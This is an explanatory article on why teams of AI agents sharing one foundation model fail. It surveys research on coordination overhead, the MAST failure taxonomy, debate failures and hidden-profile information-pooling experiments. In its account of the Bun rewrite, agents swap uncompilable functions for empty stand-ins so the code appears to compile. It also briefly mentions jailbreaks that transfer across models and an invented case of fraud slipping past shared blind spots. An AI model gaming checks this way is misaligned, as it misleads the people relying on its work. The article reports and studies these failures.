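# Why teams of AI agents built on one foundation model fail

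## What is an agent team, and why build one on a single model?

An agent team, usually called a multi-agent system in research papers, is a set of AI agents that work together on one task. Developers build these teams to write software, research broad questions on the web or run a business process from end to end, and they commonly run every agent on the same model. Such a team can fail even when each agent is capable on its own. The agents may not combine what each has found. They may also all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

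### One model, several agents

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term foundation model for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The foundation models discussed here are large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that gives it instructions, keeps a memory of its work so far and connects it to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The agent works in a loop. The model writes out a next step, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the following step.

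Suppose an online shop wants a program that decides whether a customer may have a refund. One agent, the planner, reads the shop's returns policy and writes a specification. Another, the coder, writes the program, and a third, the tester, writes tests and runs them. All three agents run on the same model. On the coder's turn, the software sends the model a text that opens with a programmer's instructions, and on the tester's turn it sends one that opens with a tester's instructions.

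*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four components: a reasoning policy Φ (normally the language model), a set of possible actions, a memory M, and a decision function π that turns the history of actions and observations into the next action. In a same-model team, Φ is identical for every member. The planner, coder and tester share the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They therefore share any gaps and errors left by the training data, as well as habits added by later training, such as a tendency to favor certain solutions or to agree too readily.

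The developer can give agents that share a model different instructions, tools, and contexts. An agent's context is the text it has in front of it when it writes its next step. Even two runs on identical text can diverge, because the model computes probabilities for the next token and the software draws one at random. But this sampling doesn't change which answers the model tends to produce. If the model gets a question wrong in nine runs out of ten, ten copies with the same context will produce about nine wrong answers.

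### Who talks to whom

Kim and colleagues sort teams by which agents may exchange messages, and arrive at four arrangements.

In the independent arrangement, several agents work on the task without communicating, and an aggregator collects their outputs. For example, three coders could each write the refund program separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them. Other builders have it take a majority vote.

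In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task, hands the parts to workers and assembles the results. The workers talk only to the orchestrator, which can check the coder's program before passing it to the tester but is also a bottleneck. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a bad division of the task harms all the work that follows, because the workers generally cannot see the whole task.

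A decentralised team has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they discuss in rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team keeps the orchestrator but also lets some workers message each other directly, so the tester could report a failed test to the coder.

This communication takes extra computation. The table shows how the number of model calls grows for a team of *n* agents that each take up to *k* steps, and the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured relative to a single agent.

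| Arrangement | Model calls grow with | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | *k* | 0% |
| Independent agents | *n* × *k* | 58% |
| Orchestrator with workers | *r* × *n* × *k*, for *r* rounds of orchestration | 285% |
| Peers | *d* × *n* × *k*, for *d* rounds of discussion | 263% |
| Hybrid | *r* × *n* × *k*, plus the peer exchanges | 515% |

Teams also have a less visible drawback. Their members have to compress what they have found into messages, while a single agent keeps everything it has read in one running memory. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Whether a team is worth using despite it depends heavily on the task. In their tests, the average result ranged from an 81% relative gain over a single agent to a 70% loss.

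### What builders hope to gain

The simplest reason to build a team is the hope of speed, since several agents can work at once. A model can only take in so much text at a time, but each agent has its own context, so a team can divide up a large body of material. Each agent can also have the tools and instructions that suit its part of the task. Finally, an agent that did not write a program may find faults that its author missed.

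Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team built mainly for the first two of these reasons. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, which search different aspects of the question in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more subagents, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. On a test question that asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them by splitting up the list, while a single agent searching step by step failed to.

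On Anthropic's internal test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the team was not strictly a same-model team, because the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A bigger problem is that the team used more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic writes that such teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain, possibly most of it, may therefore come from using more tokens, which a developer could also have let a single agent do.

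Anthropic also says it would not use a team for tasks where all the agents need the same context or where the parts depend closely on each other. In 2025 it considered most programming a poorer fit for teams. Delegation also caused problems. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

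A year later, a large programming job succeeded under close supervision. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. In the basic loop, one copy wrote code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because, he says, a copy that has written code tends to want it accepted. The reviewers caught serious faults, including code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same memory twice.

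Sumner had to supervise the team. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. Minutes into the full run, the agents began to issue version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, and he had the instructions rewritten to forbid them. Later, when told to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop that too. He also had two checks that did not depend on Claude's reviews of its own code: the Rust compiler and Bun's existing test suite. The test suite, which contains around a million assertions, had to pass on every platform before he merged the result.

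Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the work. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release Claude model for much of the job, so this too is an insider's account. Willison (2026) provides a partial outside check. He searched the copy of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) on his own computer and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the new version, but it is little evidence of the code's quality.

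Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case the port had put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of its release builds, so the operation was silently left out too. Two reviewers, also Claude, had gone over every line. This is what one would expect if the writer and reviewers shared a blind spot, but it doesn't prove that they did, because human reviewers might well have missed the same thing.

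### Why one model is the default

Developers build agent teams on a single model partly because they have few leading models to choose from. Training one costs so much that few organisations can do it, and those that do must spread the cost over many uses. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early study of what happens when many systems share components, describes sharing as endemic to foundation models for this reason.

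It would still be possible to pick three models from the list instead of one. Reid and colleagues call the single base model the status quo and give mundane reasons for it. Making agents differ takes resources, and standardising on one model makes a system easier to maintain and its behaviour easier to predict. The shop in the example would have to write and tune instructions for three models, and test the team again whenever any of the three suppliers released an update. Convenience has shaped the research as well. *Aligning AI Teams* is a case in point: *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) covers only Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic's software for running agents was the easiest to use. (It also found that good behaviour trained into a single model does not automatically carry over to a team of copies of that model, so even the predictability has limits.)

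### Lost knowledge and shared mistakes

The two risks are easy to run together, and the refund program can be used to keep them apart.

Suppose the returns policy gives customers 30 days from delivery. The planner reads this but writes only "refund within 30 days" in the specification, without saying that the period starts at delivery. The coder counts from the date of purchase. The tester also has only the specification, so it does the same and passes the program. A fuller specification would have prevented the error, as would giving the tester the policy.

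Now say the specification is complete. The coder treats every day as 24 hours long, overlooking the two days a year when the clocks change. The tester works out the expected results on the same assumption, and again the program passes. Better communication would not have helped, because none of the agents had thought of the clock changes. A second tester running on the same model might easily have made the same assumption. A different sort of check, such as a customer's complaint or a tester that makes different mistakes, might have caught the error.

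The worry about shared mistakes is older than agent teams. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that building everything on a few foundation models gives great leverage, because one improvement benefits every application, but also creates single points of failure, because every application inherits the model's defects. They were writing about separate products made by separate companies. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to agents. They used the term "foundationality" to mean that many deployed agents share similar or identical learned components. Such agents may find it easier to cooperate, they wrote, but may also fail together. As evidence, they cited studies in which the same jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) worked on several models. They also asked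 whether giving each agent a different "personality" would make a group diverse enough to prevent shared failures, and left the question open. That question applies directly to the planner, the coder and the tester, which differ in little more than their instructions and what they have read.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the same problem across whole networks of agents, calling it "homogeneity and correlated failures". If a few models power most agents, those agents share failure modes, security holes and biases. The paper suggests that choosing different models may help less than hoped, because developers train their models on largely overlapping data, and increasingly on text written by other models.

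Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, applied this worry to a single team of agents and named the problem "monoculture collapse". They give the invented example of a bank-fraud system with five specialised agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters discover a phrasing that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents talk each other into an error. Monoculture collapse can occur even if the agents never communicate, because the fault is present from the moment the developer chooses the model.

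None of these works measured how often this happens in a working team. The Gradient Institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, says that monoculture collapse was largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025, inferred from research on other kinds of algorithm, and that experiments have since begun to support it.

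## Where do agent teams break down?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs of agent teams at work and labelled what went wrong in them. Each log, called a trace, records the messages, tool calls and results of one run. The traces come from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. In one of these, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a small software company. In others, they solve mathematics problems, repair bugs or run errands across several apps.

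### How the taxonomy came about

Expert annotators read about 150 traces without a preset list of failures. They noted what went wrong, then merged and split their notes until the categories stopped changing, a method social scientists call grounded theory. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

A taxonomy like this is only useful if different readers apply it in the same way. When the annotators labelled traces independently, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so a language model (OpenAI's o1) labelled the rest using the definitions and some examples. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. A model therefore produced most of the labels in the dataset, and they are somewhat less reliable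 than the 0.88 suggests.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
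| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

"Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross-purposes, not that an AI fails to share human values. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failure labels, and one run can have several labels. The first row therefore means that 15.7% of the labels were for repeated steps, not that 15.7% of runs repeated a step.

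An agent repeats steps when it redoes finished work. In the refund team, the coder might rewrite a date function that had already passed its tests. A team continues past the point where it should stop if, for example, the tester reports that every test passes and the planner then starts another round of discussion. An agent acts against its own reasoning when it writes that it needs the returns policy and then opens the shipping policy.

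ChatDev disobeyed its task specification when Cemri and colleagues asked it for a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a new five-letter word each day. It wrote a game that drew on a fixed list of words, and it used a fixed list again when the prompt explicitly ruled one out. Checking also failed when ChatDev wrote a chess program. The reviewing agents made sure that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess, and the bugs they missed made the program unusable.

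The four most frequent failure modes, which make up 53% of the labels, could all happen to an agent working alone. It can repeat itself, carry on too long, ignore its instructions, or do something other than what it has just decided to do. So a large share of the failures counted in MAST were not necessarily caused by teamwork.

### The login that failed

The paper's login example does need more than one agent. It comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a supervisor directs agents that each handle one app.

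The supervisor needs the user's contacts, so it tells the phone agent to log in with the user's email address as the username. The phone agent has read in the login function's documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries the email address, and the login fails. The supervisor sees the failure but doesn't ask what the username should look like. More attempts fail in the same way, and the team never completes the task.

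Either agent could have saved the run with one message. The phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, which Cemri and colleagues classify as separate failure modes. Nothing in the task was hard. A single agent with the documentation and the user's details in the same context would have had everything it needed to log in, though it might also have overlooked the rule.

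As with the refund specification that left out "from delivery", the team had the knowledge, but it didn't reach the agent whose decision depended on it.

### Is the organisation to blame?

The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Each framework was tested on its own benchmark, so the range can't be used to rank the frameworks. It also doesn't measure how often teams fail in real use, although people sometimes cite it that way. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) opens by giving it as the rate at which teams fail "in production".

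Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how builders organise a team, and that better models alone won't remove them. Their most direct evidence comes from two changes to ChatDev, tested on 32 programming tasks with the model unchanged. The original version succeeded on 25.0% of the tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%, and changing how the agents review the program raised it to 40.6%.

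The three versions succeeded on 8, 11 and 13 of the 32 programs. The second version's gain of three over the first could easily be luck, and the third's gain of five is a little more convincing. But even the best version failed on most of the tasks, and the paper concludes that teams need a more thorough redesign than these changes.

A comparison elsewhere in the paper gives better evidence. When the frameworks ran on CodeLlama, a small model with 7 billion parameters, their traces received 1,381 failure labels in total. When the same frameworks ran on a Qwen model with 32 billion, the total was 506, so the model matters a great deal. But the model can't explain why, with both frameworks running on Qwen, the label for not knowing when to stop appears 94 times in ChatDev's traces and only 3 times in those of MetaGPT, another framework that imitates a software company.

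Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the model or the team's design is at fault. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a framework that first has a model recruit a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 22% and 57% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, were formatting errors that kept the team from producing any final answer. The model could be blamed for not following the format, but so could the builder, for choosing a design that fails when the format isn't followed.

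Some later papers greatly overstate the evidence that failures come from how agent teams are organised. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov credit Cemri and colleagues with finding that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the model. That figure is probably the sum of two categories in an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that version's shares, 41.77% for specification and 36.94% for misalignment between agents, which add up to 78.7%. The corresponding sum in the full dataset is 76.5%. Neither sum can support the claim, because a label such as "repeating steps" describes what happened but not why, and either a weak model or a bad design can cause the repetition.

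Cemri and colleagues also found failure modes in successful runs, so a mode's presence in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. Testing whether the team's organisation is the reason also requires a single-agent baseline, because a count of team failures doesn't show whether a single agent would have failed just as often on the same tasks.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a cleaner test of organisation. They arranged agents in five ways, all on Claude Opus 4.6, and had them forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, an online betting market. Every arrangement had the same tools and information, and none could search the web. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no arrangement differed significantly from any other. With only 100 questions, the experiment could have missed real differences. Forecasting without new information also gives a team little work to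 divide, so organisation probably matters less there than in writing a large program.

### Do newer teams fail in the same ways?

The MAST dataset uses models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5. Later models might lose their place or repeat themselves less. Finding out would require rerunning the whole study on current models, and the studies that have reused the taxonomy are narrower.

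Faulty checking has been the most reliable sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigation agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that faulty checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. For one model, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. It was also common in successful runs for the other two models, appearing in 43% of them for one (against 83% of failed runs) and 50% for the other (against 94%).

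*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which gave a working agent a stronger model to consult, found failures closer to the login example. It sorted the failed runs with MAST. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, verification failures were common with or without the adviser. When the system rather than the agent decided when to consult the adviser, a new kind of failure also became common, in which the agent ignored the advice it received. This happened much less on τ²-bench, where the tasks are customer-service conversations.

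Agents built on newer models are still not dependable. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% in all three. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effects of teamwork, but a team of such agents has members that sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do.

MAST also leaves out much of what breaks in working software. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, gathered 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, the site where developers share code and report bugs. They examined 50 in detail and judged that 39 did not fit MAST. These reports cluster around tools, outside services and infrastructure. For example, a valid request may fail because the service has changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report such faults more readily than a muddled conversation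 between agents. Their study also covers single agents, which MAST doesn't try to do, and they grant that MAST draws finer distinctions about coordination.

Even the most frequent failure mode depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It argues that repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent holds its own context. The percentages in the MAST table describe seven frameworks, so a builder with a different design shouldn't expect the same percentages.

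### When the agents debate

In many teams, the agents all answer the same question and argue until they agree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate taxonomy for these discussions. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in fields including medicine, finance, ethics and programming, typically with three, five or seven agents. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-OSS-120B.

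In most of the tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then saw the other agents' answers and reasons and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator usually picked the final answer. Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy comes from the 3,211 of these that took more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling, and human annotators checked a sample of 200.

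| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error or keep a correction | 95% |
| Consensus | The group agrees too early or settles badly | 83% |
| Coordination | The moderator, the roles or the rules of debate cause or worsen the error | 53% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find evidence or don't use it properly | 45% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question or argues badly | 43% |
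| Communication | Agents don't exchange or challenge each other's reasoning well | 14% |

A debate can fall into several categories, so these shares add up to far more than 100%. The first share is also less informative than it looks, because a group that ends up wrong after several rounds of discussion has, almost by definition, failed to repair an error.

Pitre and colleagues therefore compared the failures with 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. They conclude that a debate's success depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

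The labelling makes that conclusion shaky. Pitre and colleagues told the labelling model when a debate had failed and asked it to explain why, but they didn't tell it the outcome of successful debates. They also had a model label 152 pairs of debates without knowing the outcomes. Each pair was on the same question, with one right and one wrong result. Premature consensus and two kinds of failed recovery were each about as common in the debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. Much of the large gap in the first comparison may come from the labelling, or from the failed debates having had harder questions.

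Their comparison of designs is more solid, because it changed one thing at a time and kept the questions the same. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made the agents switch answers less often but didn't make the group right more often. Larger groups were also more likely to override a member that had been right at the start, which happened in 11.4% of debates among three agents and 17.7% among seven. In debates of this kind, the evidence available to the agents seems to matter more than how they are organised.

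The paper also reports that teams built on one model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, and suggests that this is because they share blind spots. But its appendix says that the two kinds of team answered different questions and shouldn't be compared.

Pitre and colleagues then tried to predict problems one round ahead. After each round, they used a small statistical model whose inputs were the split of answers, which agents had changed their answers, and the agents' stated confidence, but not the text of their messages. It predicted 69% of the cases of premature consensus, 70% of those in which the group failed to settle a disagreement, and 74% of those in which the group never recovered after an agent had answered "unknown". The introduction calls this very high recall, but the model missed more than a quarter of the cases of each type.

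False alarms were also a problem. For unsettled disagreements, only about half of the debates that set off a warning went on to have the error, and overall accuracy was 58%, against 55% for never warning. The "unknown" cases were much easier to predict, but a simple rule that warns whenever an agent abstains caught 92% of them, though with more false alarms. Since all three errors were about as common in correct debates as in wrong ones, a builder would learn little from even a perfect warning about whether the answer was wrong.

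Withheld information, the fault in the login example, hardly appears in either taxonomy. It accounts for 0.8% of the MAST labels, and Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in 29 of their 3,211 failed debates. These low figures are weak evidence that the fault is rare, because in many of the debates all the agents had the same material and so had little to withhold. Someone reading a trace can also notice a missing fact only if it appears in the log, as the rule about phone numbers did. To measure how often agents withhold useful facts, an experimenter has to decide beforehand which agent knows what.

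## Can a team combine knowledge that is split between its agents?

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task. A group has to choose between several options. Each member gets a set of facts that everyone shares, plus some that nobody else has. The experimenter divides the facts so that the shared ones favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the private ones. Members don't know beforehand which of their facts are private.

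Groups of people are bad at combining knowledge that is split between their members. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience*, a 2012 meta-analysis found that such groups talk much more about the facts they share than about the private ones, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members hold it. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they hold. A fact that all four hold then has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one holds has a 30% chance. The chance that four different private facts all come up is 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. The group is therefore more likely to hear the shared facts, which favor the wrong option, than the private ones.

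### Where should the village go?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the hidden-profile task for teams of AI agents. In one of its tasks, four agents must choose among three evacuation sites. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Option | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
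|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge over the river leads there. The hotels are ready, with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | |

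On the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice, and no single private fact changes that. Agent 1 knows that the river is high but also that the bridge is still clear. Agent 2 knows about the dam but not how little room the water has left. Together, these facts mean that the bridge is about to flood. Agent 4 knows that a fire has stopped the truck but not where the truck was going, and agent 3 knows only where it was going. Together they can work out that the way to East Town is blocked. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. If any one of the four agents keeps quiet, West City or East Town still looks better.

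Li and colleagues measure accuracy before the agents talk, after they talk, and in a separate condition where every agent has all eleven facts from the start. This last condition shows whether the model can solve the puzzle at all. By default, accuracy means the share of agents, not teams, that pick the right option.

### Fifteen models, 65 tasks

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks, on subjects ranging from healthcare to cultural preservation. Li and colleagues wrote three by hand and adapted five from studies of people. For the other 57, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and kept those that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

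They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, agents with split information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the information. Unlike in the usual single-agent baseline, the single agent had more information than any member of the team. The gap therefore measures what a team loses when its members start with different facts and can share them only through conversation.

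Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1%, but that was still 31 points below its score with full information. Models that were good at solving the puzzles were not always good at pooling information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower when the information was split, the largest drop of any model. GPT-5-Nano did no better after discussion than before it.

Li and colleagues also gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people with full information. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with full information. So people closed a little over half the gap by talking, while the agents closed under a third of it, even though the agents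 scored higher with full information. The people did not attempt the other 62 tasks, so their 38.5% can't be compared with Gemini-2.5-Pro's 67.1%.

### Do the agents fail to share facts or to use them?

A team could fail because its agents never share their private facts, or because they share them and still draw the wrong conclusion. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. They did this on 18 tasks, the three handwritten ones and 15 drawn at random from the rest. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

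The agents could evidently use the facts once somebody had stated them, but they failed to volunteer their own facts and ask for those of others. This fits the transcripts, in which agents on weaker models settled on a choice early, with remarks such as "I agree—let's choose East Town", whereas agents on Gemini-2.5-Pro noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

Another version of the experiment added a secretary, an agent that summarised the discussion after every round. GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%. A summary can't contain a fact that no agent has mentioned. But Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71.3%, so repeating what agents had already said helped some teams a good deal.

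The result for GPT-4.1 is partly built into the benchmark, since nearly all the tasks were selected on the condition that GPT-4.1 could solve them with full information. The experiment therefore shows where teams fail only on problems that are easy to solve once the facts are in one place. On harder problems, teams can fail after gathering the facts. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the data for a computation among agents and finds that they organise their communication sensibly but still fail to compute the right answer. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) compares the two benchmarks and notes that the agents in Silo-Bench may exchange enough information but not integrate it. Similarly, *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that human groups with a language model as facilitator shared more information but didn't make better decisions.

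### More talk, more agents, more dissent

Letting agents talk for longer doesn't seem to solve the problem when they fail to share facts. With GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks, accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the drop after 15 rounds could be chance.

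Instructions had a larger effect on the same three tasks. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, but this was well below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 achieved with full information. Agents told to share everything still had to do so in messages that the standard prompt limits to one or two sentences. Asking agents to be cooperative, or to reason step by step, made little difference.

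Larger teams seemed to do worse. Discussion added 34.8 points to GPT-4.1's accuracy in teams of three, 25 points in teams of four and only 0.6 points in teams of seven. Li and colleagues generated 15 extra tasks for this comparison, five each for teams of five, six and seven. *Proxifield* (2026) explains that each agent in a HiddenBench task receives one private item, so the number of items determines the number of agents. A team of seven therefore had seven private facts to bring out, and it worked on different tasks from the smaller teams. The decline wasn't steady, since teams of six improved more than teams of five. The results show that pooling gets harder as a problem is cut into more pieces, but not what happens when a builder adds agents to a problem that stays the same.

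Dissent had the least predictable effect. Li and colleagues told some of the four agents to take an adversarial stance, again on three tasks. One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, while two or three helped much less. GPT-5-Mini never chose correctly without a dissenter and reached 36.1% accuracy with two. Gemini-2.5-Flash had 88.9% accuracy when no agent was told to dissent, but only 30.6% with one dissenter. Its agents were apparently already sharing the facts, and the dissenter disrupted this.

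These figures come from few discussions. Except for GPT-4.1's, every score is a multiple of 1/36, which is consistent with three runs of each of three tasks, with four votes per run. A fall of 58 points is still hard to explain by chance, but there is too little data to tell how many dissenters work best for any given model.

### Exchange first, then decide

The most practical result is a two-stage protocol. In the exchange stage, which has two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. The protocol doesn't tell the agents that their information differs.

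On the 18 tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7% and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

This works in the evacuation task because an agent that has to say why the leading option might be a mistake will look to its private fact. If West City is in the lead, agent 2's obvious objection is the dam, which it might never have mentioned without being asked. Each agent also holds only one private fact and has room for at least two facts over the two rounds, so it is unlikely to leave out the one that matters. An agent that has just read 200 pages would find it much harder to choose which facts to share.

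The size of the improvement is less certain because the baseline accuracies on the 18 tasks are strangely low. The table shows accuracy on each set of tasks after ordinary discussion, with no dissenters or special instructions.

| Model | 3 tasks | 18 tasks | 65 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 3.7% | about 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 17.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 4.3% | 39.4% |

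(The 34% is an average of GPT-4.1's results for teams of three and four, weighted by the number of tasks.)

The 18 tasks include the three handwritten ones. If Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had scored 66.7% on those three again and zero on the other 15, its average would have been 11.1%, not 4.3%. So the difficulty of the tasks can't fully explain the lower average. The set-up or the scoring may have differed between the experiments, or the results may vary a lot from run to run. Scores from different sets shouldn't be compared in any case. The protocol's true benefit may be well below the 76 points reported for GPT-4.1, but it is probably real, since 80.0% is far above any score GPT-4.1 got in ordinary discussion.

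### What the agents weren't told

One limitation of the benchmark is that GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and its own successes and failures determined which tasks were kept. Another model might have written different puzzles or found different ones misleading. But this can't explain the main result, because all 15 models did poorly before discussion and most scored above 80% with full information.

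A more serious objection is that the agents didn't know their information differed. The prompt gives each agent a shuffled list of facts and doesn't mark any as private. An agent that assumes everyone has the same list has no reason to share it. Li and colleagues regard this as the point of the test, since recognising that others may know something different is part of the skill. They also follow the experiments on people. But a developer who splits a task normally knows which agent has read what and can tell the agents. In the refund team, the developer could easily tell the planner that the coder hasn't seen the returns policy.

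Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they held different information raised their score to only 36.7%, so not knowing this wasn't their only problem. But that figure comes from three tasks and one model, and later work suggests that the set-up greatly affects the results.

### Steering the discussion

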